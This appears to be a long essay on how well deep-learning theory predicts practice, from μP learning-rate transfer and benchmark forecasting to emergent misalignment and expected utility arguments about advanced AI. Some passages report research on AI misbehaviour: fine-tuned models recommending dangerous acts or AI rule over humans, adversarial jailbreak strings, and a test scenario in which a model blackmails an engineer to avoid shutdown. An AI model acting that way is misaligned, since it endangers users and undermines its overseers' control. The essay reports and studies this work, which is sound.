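Theorists can use the equations of an infinitely wide network that learns features to work out how a finite network's settings should change as it gets wider, even though nobody can fully solve those equations. Engineers can then tune the learning rate on a small network and calculate the right one for a large network, a method known as hyperparameter transfer. Even people who doubt the value of deep learning theory often name this method as the exception.

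Without a correction, the best learning rate depends on a network's width, the number of neurons per layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network made the widest one perform very badly or fail to train.

### Why wider networks need smaller steps

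Yang and colleagues explain the shift with a network that has one input x, n hidden neurons without activation functions, and one output:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)·x

In standard practice, each u starts at a random value of typical size 1 and each v at one of typical size 1/√n. The products have random signs and largely cancel, so the output starts at about the same size whatever the width.

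Suppose that x is 1 and the output is too low by an amount e. With half the squared error as the loss, one step of gradient descent adds ηe·u to each v and ηe·v to each u. The output then rises by

ηe(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + ηe(v₁² + … + vₙ²)

plus a much smaller term. Squares are never negative, so nothing cancels. The first sum is about n and the second about 1, which makes the rise about ηe(n + 1).

At width 256, a learning rate of 1/257, or about 0.0039, removes the error in one step. At width 8,192, the same rate moves the output by about 32 times the error (8,193/257), so an output that was 1 too low ends up about 31 too high.

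Lowering the rate to 1/8,193 would fix the output, but the u's would then hardly move. In a transformer, a lower rate for the whole network has a similar effect on the token embeddings. The layers therefore need different corrections. For a network m times wider than the one the engineer tuned, the correction divides the learning rate of the v's by m and multiplies that of the u's by m. It also starts the v's with a variance of 1/(nm) instead of 1/n. With n = 8,192 and m = 32, the rise becomes

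ηe(8,192/32 + 1) = 257ηe

and the learning rate of 0.0039 again removes the error in one step. The random starting values make these figures approximate, but the approximation improves with width.

### The maximal update parameterization

Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the general rules in 2020 and called them the maximal update parameterization, or μP. They required every layer to change as much as possible during training without making the network's internal values grow with width.

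Most of a large network's parameters are in its hidden layers, where each neuron multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. Random starting weights of size 1/√n give a total of about 1, because the terms partly cancel. The weight updates line up with the inputs, so their effects add up, and each update must be of size 1/n to keep the change in the total about 1. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, so the learning rate for hidden layers must fall as 1/n.

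The table shows how each setting should change with the width n.

| Setting | Input layer | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the starting weights | Constant | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate, gradient descent | n | Constant | 1/n |
| Learning rate, Adam | Constant | 1/n | 1/n |

μP has one more rule for transformers, which compare tokens by multiplying two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Because the lists become aligned during training, μP divides the total by d instead of the usual √d.

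If an engineer using Adam finds that 0.003 is the best learning rate at width 256, the input layer keeps that rate at width 8,192. The hidden and output layers use 0.003/32, or about 0.00009. When Yang and colleagues applied the rules for gradient descent to their image classifiers, the best base rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

### Tests on language models

Yang and colleagues then tuned a language model with 13 million parameters and used its settings for BERT-large, which has 350 million. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683 with these settings, compared with 1.731 with settings that other engineers had already tuned well. Copying the small model's settings without the correction made training diverge.

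Their largest test was on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They tuned the settings on a model 168 times smaller, with 40 million parameters, using 7 per cent of the compute needed to train the large model. With the transferred settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on benchmarks as the original GPT-3 model twice its size. But the new run used a different form of attention by mistake, and the model with transferred settings trained at higher numerical precision. Either difference could account for part of the gain.

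The method also works in reverse. When the training of a model with 6 billion parameters kept breaking down, researchers transferred its settings to a model with 100 million and reproduced the problem. They then solved it by finding better settings on the small model. This is good evidence that the rules capture something about the cause of the instability, because a formula fitted only to the best learning rates would not predict the effects of bad ones.

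### Adding layers

The rules for width don't cover depth. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, and the total can change too much if there are many layers. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared ways of scaling down each layer's contribution:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + L^(−α)·F(h(ℓ))

where h is the running total, F is what layer ℓ computes, and L is the number of layers. Earlier theorists had favoured α = ½ and argued that no value of α would allow proper transfer across depth. Dey and colleagues found that α = 1 does. With this value, which they call CompleteP, the best learning rate stayed about the same from 2 layers to 128. With α = ½, or with μP alone, it shifted.

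Both values of α can keep the total change steady as layers are added, but α = ½ also requires a lower learning rate in deeper networks. Each layer's parameters then move so little that the layer approaches the lazy regime. CompleteP used 12 per cent less compute than μP for models of about 1.9 billion parameters with the best proportions, and 34 per cent less for very deep models with 179 layers. The learning rate mattered less when the models trained on more data, so predicting it exactly is less useful for long training runs.

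### Why a narrow network can be enough

Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate converges at a smaller width than the loss does. If both converged at the same width, a small network wide enough to give the right learning rate would already have about the same loss as the large one.

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that under μP the best learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero as the width n grows, whereas under standard practice it falls towards zero. The proof covers only deep linear networks trained by gradient descent. After one training step, the distance from the fixed value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. With a single training example, the fixed value is 1/(LK), where L is the number of trained layers and K is the average squared input. This value still depends on depth, which is one reason depth needs its own rule.

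A proof that the best learning rate converges as networks get wider doesn't show that it converges fast enough for transfer to save compute. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, compare two gaps. The first is the difference in loss between a narrow network and an infinitely wide one, with both tuned perfectly. The second is the extra loss from using the narrow network's best learning rate in the infinitely wide one. Transfer saves compute if the second gap shrinks faster than the first as the narrow network is widened. In one simplified, solvable model, making the network ten times wider cuts the first gap by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100.

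They also found cases where transfer doesn't help, even under μP. When a two-layer network learned to tell whether a point lies inside a ball, the second gap shrank no faster than the first. In another artificial task, the best learning rate held steady up to a width of 8,192 and then changed abruptly. An engineer who had tested only narrower networks would have had no warning of this change, just as Blasius had none with pipe friction.

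Learning rates seem to transfer well between language models of different widths. Ghosh and colleagues trained small transformers with Adam and found that the learning rate tuned at width 128 was practically the best at 2,048. Most of the fall in loss came from changes in a few dozen directions per layer, which were nearly the same at every width. Extra width mainly improved the remaining directions, which had little effect on the best learning rate. With Muon, a newer method that spreads each update over many directions, the transferred rate was noticeably worse for wide networks. It is plausible that the rate transfers under Adam because it depends mostly on those few dozen directions, but the evidence for this in transformers is still qualitative.

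### Weight decay, batch size and training length

The derivation of μP describes the start of training, and its assumptions may fail later. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how closely the weights and their updates line up with a layer's inputs. According to μP, the updates should line up better than the weights do, by a factor that grows as the square root of the network's width. This was true at first, but the factor soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks need updates of the same size relative to their weights, so μP makes the updates in wide networks too small.

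The learning rate still transferred because of weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, usually by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. The shrinking and the updates eventually balance, and the size of the updates relative to the parameters then depends only on ηλ. If an engineer divides η by 32 and multiplies λ by 32, ηλ stays the same and μP's correction gradually disappears. If λ stays fixed, the correction persists and the learning rate transfers poorly in long runs. So the prediction is right partly because one error offsets another, as in Le Verrier's calculation of Neptune's position. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly gives training a gentler start, and they could sometimes get the same benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually.

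They attribute the failed assumption partly to batch size. In the infinite-width limit, a network is much wider than the number of examples in a batch, but in their experiments each batch had about a million tokens and no layer had more than 6,144 inputs. A training update's effect on one token includes contributions from all the other tokens in the batch. If the tokens were unrelated, these contributions would together be about √(1,048,576/6,144), or 13, times as large as the token's own. By this measure, ordinary language-model training does not meet the conditions of the limit used to derive μP.

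The best learning rate also depends on training length. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) tests mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. It reports that the learning rate transfers across width in these models, but that longer training needs a lower rate. It proposes dividing the rate by the cube root of the increase in training length, so training for eight times as long would halve the rate. This rule comes from experiments, not from the infinite-width limit. Other researchers are trying to combine all these corrections. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) applies one such combination to a model with 7.2 billion parameters trained on 143 billion tokens.

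### Do engineers need the theory?

Critics argue that engineers could have found these rules by experiment or from a toy model, and that people who build large language models say they have little use for academic theory. Simon and colleagues, among the field's strongest supporters, agree that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

The best evidence for the experimental route comes from Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* They tuned mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a power law for the best learning rate:

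η ∝ N^(−0.22)·D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. The exponent for data is close to the cube-root rule. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The fitted law gave better results than μP on both, and on the smaller model it raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.2 to 43.5 per cent. Part of the reason is that their models already normalize the numbers used to compare tokens. When Zhou and colleagues left this step out of the calculation, the growth with width that μP is meant to prevent came back.

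Their test shows that changing the architecture can remove much of the need for μP. It doesn't refute the width rule, because they combined the rule with separate corrections for depth, weight decay and training length, any of which could have been at fault. They also extrapolated their fitted law by only 0.6 orders of magnitude in model size, and nobody knows whether it would hold over two.

Published training recipes are good evidence that engineers use the theory anyway. Kosson and colleagues list several language models whose recipes include versions of μP, among them Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. They add that Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4, that configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that it used μP, and that the GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, though a citation doesn't prove that OpenAI used the method.

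The objection that the main correction comes from a toy model, the network with n hidden neurons, is weaker, because physicists also build theories by calculating from simplified systems. The calculation also showed that different layers need different learning rates, which engineers would not discover by tuning a single rate for the whole network. Yang and Hu had the rules before anyone tested them on a model with billions of parameters, so the rules' success there was an advance prediction.

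μP predicts only how the best settings change with size. Their actual values still come from trial and error on a small network, and μP doesn't predict the large network's loss or abilities. Like the Reynolds number for pipes, it removes size from one part of the problem. The longest of these transfers cover about two orders of magnitude: 2.2 in parameters for the GPT-3 model, 1.8 in width for the image classifiers and 1.8 in depth for CompleteP. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have studied μP in ordinary transformers with up to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than in the largest version of GPT-3.

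## Predicting what new models can do and how they will behave

People who use a model care less about its loss than about whether it can fix their program and whether it will lie to them. Forecasts of these capabilities and behaviours rest on trends, rules of thumb or theories. A trend is a curve fitted to past measurements and then extended. A rule of thumb is a regularity that has held in many cases, but it gives no numbers and nobody knows where it stops holding. A theory derives its prediction from something researchers can measure beforehand, and it implies where the prediction should fail. Most successful forecasts have come from trends and rules of thumb.

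### How a smooth loss can hide a jump in the score

Developers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Suppose each answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Its loss on each token is −ln p.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss | Score |
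|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The loss halves between the first two rows while the score stays close to zero. Someone who saw only the score would think the model had learned nothing, and would then be surprised when the score rose rapidly.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then the score jumped. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most such jumps came from how the tasks were scored. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks,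 more than 92 per cent of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size.

Their reply explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain threshold, even with smoother scoring. Partial credit doesn't help a user who needs the right sum, but forecasters can extrapolate the smoother measure and then work out what it implies for the score on exact answers.

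### Forecasting benchmark scores

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted the score directly:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is the training compute. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. A model that starts at 1 per cent would score 10, 32, 56 and 75 per cent after successive increases, so the formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants.

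Researchers at Apple tested a simple formula for predicting benchmark scores on models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted its constants to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a more complex formula, a broken scaling law with one bend. Each formula was more accurate than the other on six benchmarks. The simpler formula's largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

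This is a good result, but it extrapolates over only about 0.8 orders of magnitude, with the same architecture and data mixture. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance from the fit, because those scores were noisy. Their method can therefore extrapolate an improvement that has already begun, but it can't predict when a model scoring at chance will start to improve.

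OpenAI had extrapolated further for GPT-4, predicting its average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The average improved smoothly as models grew, but performance on some individual problems got worse.

### Trends over time

Other forecasters plot the performance of the best available models against their release dates. Extrapolating from these plots is riskier, because compute, data and training methods all change from year to year and may not keep changing at the same pace.

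The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024. At 8 points a year, the record would have reached about 154 by November 2026, but the actual record was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Extrapolating the old trend would have correctly predicted that models would keep improving, but would have predicted less than half of the gain.

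The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, while models without this training have improved by 6 points a year. The old trend therefore continued at a slightly slower pace for the kind of model it was based on, but nothing in the earlier scores indicated that reasoning models were coming.

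METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, that the model completes about half the time. The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and in November 2025 it was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At the same rate, it would reach about 18 hours in December 2026. By then, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend gave roughly the right scale of progress. It was probably too slow, since Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon had sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

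The exact error is hard to determine because models have outgrown the tests. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a different set of machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. It gives a horizon of about 22 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in the same month as Claude Opus 4.5. The growth rate seems to differ less between sets of tasks than the horizon does.

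### Two rules of thumb from 2022

Jacob Steinhardt's 2022 essay, which used the phage group as an example of findings that generalize, also forecast how networks would behave. The first forecast concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a network fail. Researchers discovered them in image classifiers in 2013. Steinhardt expected them to persist as networks gained new abilities, and expected adversarial training, which means training the network on such inputs, to remain the main partial remedy.

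The forecast that adversarial attacks would persist has held up well. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd characters that made chatbots answer requests they normally refuse. They developed the strings on freely available models, and some also worked on commercial ones. Another team trained a program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human, although amateurs could beat the attacking program. Adversarial training later protected KataGo against the known attack but not against newly trained attackers. In 2026 researchers were still trying to stop users from bypassing chatbots' restrictions with prompts. But the rule gives no estimate of how often an attack will succeed or how much work it will take.

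Steinhardt also forecast how networks would behave in situations that their training data doesn't cover. He expected a network with diverse training data and high accuracy on familiar inputs to generalize in one of a few plausible ways. A network that had seen only American street signs might ignore the text on a French one or mistake it for a similar American sign, but it wouldn't respond at random. On a scale from 0 (completely random) to 10 (exactly as intended), he rated networks' generalization at about 8. He also thought weak hints would usually be enough to steer a capable network towards the intended behaviour.

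### Emergent misalignment

An experiment from early 2025 was a hard test of that second forecast. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what its developers intended. Some recommended dangerous acts or argued that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, the effect almost disappeared, although the code was the same.

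Betley and colleagues had not expected this and found it by accident. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and the researchers rated the real ones as very surprising. They named the phenomenon emergent misalignment.

The result supports Steinhardt's claim that networks generalize in a few plausible ways, since the model became something like a recognizable villain instead of making random errors. It fits less well with his 8 out of 10, because a small amount of data was enough to steer the model, but in a direction nobody intended. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred harmless examples could also restore a misaligned model's good behaviour.

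Other training data produce the effect too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 41 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27, 35 and 27 per cent after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data.

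*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that these percentages depend on the questions, on the model that judges the answers and on the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. It compares eight models and finds no clear relation between their size and their susceptibility. *Position* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences; 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) still counted as misaligned. Either harmless data can cause a little misalignment, or the test also counts answers that are merely odd. Rates of a few per cent are therefore hard to interpret, though rates of 30 or 40 per cent are too high to be explained this way.

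### Predicting how far the misalignment spreads

Researchers have explained emergent misalignment mostly in terms of personas, the characters a model can imitate because it has read so much about them. Insecure code fits a malicious character better than a competent assistant, so training on it may push the model towards the malicious one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. Both explanations are of a known result, but some work on personas has led to predictions.

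Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one field and measured how often they gave unsafe answers there and in other fields. They found a relation of the form

Φ⁻¹(p_other) = a + b·Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where p_trained is the rate of unsafe answers in the field used for training and p_other is the rate in another field. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. To take made-up constants, if a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, then a rate of 50 per cent in the training field goes with 31 per cent in the other field, and 84 per cent goes with 54 per cent.

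For each pair of fields, one line fitted most of the models and training settings. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line without changing the line much, but updating only certain layers did change it. For the line from medical advice to home-repair advice, the slope b was 0.63 when only the first three layers were updated and 0.37 when only the last three were.

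They also predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four models. The predictions accounted for a median of 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 per cent for sycophancy. For one pair of fields, the slope was 0.16 for a model called OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. The relation is a useful empirical law, but it requires measurements for every new pair of fields. It also requires an already fine-tuned model, so it can't predict from the training data alone whether misalignment will appear.

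Two other studies predicted misalignment from measurements taken before or early in fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity in response to a question, recorded before fine-tuning, could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code forecast the model's drift over the next 375 steps. Nadaf also identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to carry the effect. Blocking them during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but it comes from a single model, and blocking the directions also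 stopped that model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

### Does training for good behaviour carry over?

Developers want a small amount of training to improve behaviour everywhere, the opposite of emergent misalignment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, testing older versions of the company's model Claude in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI reads company emails and learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22 per cent of cases, averaged over three such tests.

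They first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. Examples that also included good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. They then tried conversations much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This matched the best result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit, whereas training on scenarios like the test had improved the test score without a comparable improvement in the audit.

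Kutasov and colleagues call the success of the advice data surprising, but it led them to predict that documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, would also help. In another experiment, these documents, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although they contained nothing aimed at blackmail. The researchers had predicted the direction of the change but not its size. Their recommendation to teach reasons as well as actions is a promising rule of thumb, but it has been tested mainly on small and medium-sized models from one company.

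Other results show that a model's behaviour can depend on details that are easy to overlook. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical alignment training, but the models generalized to different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, tried to remove unwanted behaviours from Google's Gemini by filtering its training data. For two of the behaviours, deleting certain prompts didn't help, but keeping those prompts and having a different model write the answers did. They don't know what in the remaining data caused the behaviour.

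Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and reported which ones worked best, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also reported the best results of a search. They had AI agents look for training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In each case, researchers had to run the training and test the result to find out how far it would generalize.

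### Singular learning theory

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment needs a theory of how training data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure shapes its behaviour. They think testing isn't enough, because two networks can do equally well on the same data by different methods. For example, "triple the input" and "add 4" both turn 2 into 6. Most of their proposal is a research programme, but one part, singular learning theory, already has a mathematical form.

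The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory over more than two decades. It describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters instead of following one path by gradient descent. For the settings close to a given solution, the theory gives a score of approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. The local learning coefficient λ measures the solution's complexity. A lower F means a higher probability. In simple statistical models λ is half the number of parameters. It can be much smaller in neural networks, because many different settings produce the same outputs.

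Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a λ higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, the lower loss gives the accurate solution a 10-point advantage and the higher λ gives it a 35-point penalty, so the simple solution is far more probable. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 points and the penalty is 46, so the accurate solution is more probable. The switch comes at about 4,200 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution could be misaligned, such as telling users what they want to hear, and that training might produce it even if honesty fitted the data slightly better.

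Singular learning theory predicts that learning can proceed in stages, from simple solutions to complex ones. Small language models learn this way, first picking up pairs of neighbouring words and then longer patterns, and researchers have studied the stages by estimating λ, the theory's measure of complexity. But deep linear networks also learn in stages, and this can be explained without the theory. The theory did not predict emergent misalignment. To predict it, someone would have had to identify the competing solutions in a large model and estimate their losses and complexities before fine-tuning.

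*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay by a researcher who likes the theory, argues that its formula probably doesn't apply to realistic networks. The formula is exact when the number of examples goes to infinity while the network stays the same size, but real networks have so many parameters that they may never come close to this limit. The essay gives two cases in which the formula fails. In one, networks learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A different theory, which treats the neurons as random draws from a common distribution, correctly predicts the result. In the other, a simpler table of numbers approximates a layer's parameters. The formula requires a clear gap between the components that matter and those that are exactly zero, but in trained networks the sizes decrease gradually from one component to the next. The essay still considers measurements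 of λ informative, even if the formula doesn't hold.

Neither singular learning theory nor its critics' alternatives cover reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Apollo Research on 3 December 2026, proposes a way to measure which pressures in this kind of training make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research tested the framework on several models and training methods, but other researchers have not yet had time to test it on others. The framework is based on measurements of training, unlike the older argument that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

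## Expected utility theory as a prediction about advanced AI

The argument that capable agents maximize expected utility does not depend on how those agents work. Its supporters apply it equally to a person, a trained network and a machine far more intelligent than any that exists.

### Utilities and money pumps

A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. Expected utility theory holds that the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

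EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

where u(o) is the utility of outcome o, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Suppose that someone gives a sunny day at the beach a utility of 10, a wet one 0 and a museum visit 6. If the chance of sun is 70 per cent, the beach has an expected utility of 7 and beats the museum. If it is 50 per cent, the beach has only 5 and the museum wins.

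In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent has such a utility function if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity), and some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two options with the same chance of a third must not change which one it prefers (independence). *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) applies these axioms to language models.

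Money-pump arguments are meant to show that breaking an axiom is costly. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 10 cents for any swap it likes. If it starts with juice, a trader can offer it coffee, then tea, then juice again, charging 10 cents for each swap. The agent ends up with juice again but has lost 30 cents, and after 100 rounds it has lost $30. An agent with utilities of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice would stop trading once it had tea.

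The argument is that a capable agent would not waste resources like this, so its preferences must satisfy the axioms. This doesn't quite follow, because an agent that foresees the cycle may refuse the first trade without changing its preferences, although philosophers have devised more elaborate money pumps for such agents. The agent may also never meet anyone who offers the trades.

Even if the conclusion is right, it may predict very little. The agent that lost $30 could be maximizing utility if it enjoys swapping drinks more than it values the money. Any behaviour maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. The theory makes predictions only if we also assume something about what the agent's utilities depend on and how stable they are.

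### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated by text chat how far to rely on expected utility theory. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected advanced AI to pursue its goals so effectively that it would kill everyone. Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked what the theory behind this view had successfully predicted.

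Ngo thought that deep theories give insight into unexpected areas. For example, although most of what evolutionary theory explains was already known, biologists have also derived a range of new predictions from it. He found it strange that a theory could make such strong claims about things nobody can yet check but offer so little about things people can check.

Yudkowsky replied that this rarely happens because the theory's deep predictions "are covered by shallow predictions that people made earlier". Evolutionary theory predicts that humans will enjoy sex, but people give it no credit for this because they already knew it. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops them from making money in one way, they will look for another. He thought the Apollo programme was better evidence than anything in economics, because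 evolution had shaped humans for the savannah and they still went to the Moon.

He explained this by arguing that, although the human brain is large, what makes its behaviour coherent is simple, and a very simple pattern can generalize even between weakly similar situations. Simplicity alone is weak support, since Blasius's friction law was also simple but failed when extrapolated to high Reynolds numbers. A symmetry or a known mechanism would be a stronger reason to extrapolate, and the nearest thing to a mechanism here is the pressure that training or evolution puts on an agent not to waste resources.

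Ngo worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and he knew of almost no reliable protection against this except falsifiable predictions. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people who refuse to reason from them end up relying on theories they haven't stated. Ngo thought that having only two examples made it worse that the theory had not successfully predicted anything about either.

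Yudkowsky did make one advance prediction, that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to the possible courses of events that lead to them. He predicted that the network would then, "by default, usually, roughly", multiply these weights to divide limited resources among competing plans.

He also said he was less confident than he would be in physics. In thermodynamics, he said, he would just tell the inventor of a perpetual motion machine that nobody can build one, and there would be no debate. He reserved that kind of confidence for detailed formal theories that had made detailed, correct advance predictions. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who acts on a guess about which way is north, but without the confidence of someone with a map. The two men largely agreed that the theory lacked a record of advance predictions,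 but disagreed about how much anyone should believe it without one.

In later comments Ngo argued that expected utility is well defined only in very limited artificial settings, and that elsewhere it might be only a metaphor, like applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows. Yudkowsky replied that probability theory is a different kind of idea from Newton's theory of gravity, and nobody expects it to predict a new planet as Newton's theory predicted Neptune. He thought the proper question was whether some real thing is close enough to the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything, and that impressive advance predictions would help to show this. Yudkowsky's distinction is fair, but the claim that trained networks come close to satisfying the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still needs experimental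 evidence, even though the theorem itself does not.

### A proposed test on bacteria

One commenter on the dialogue proposed a test in biology. Bacteria can often turn a chemical A into B and also B into A, because either can be scarce at different times. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, much like a money pump. The commenter predicted that at any moment biologists could assign a value to every chemical in the cell, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If A is worth 5, B is worth 3 and each reaction uses energy worth 1, the cell should turn B into A, which uses 4 to make 5, and suppress the reverse reaction, which uses 6 to make 3.

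This tests utility without the "expected" part. To test that part, the commenter suggested looking at resources that an organism stores, such as fat. Their value should be an average of their values in the environments the organism might face next, weighted by how likely each environment is.

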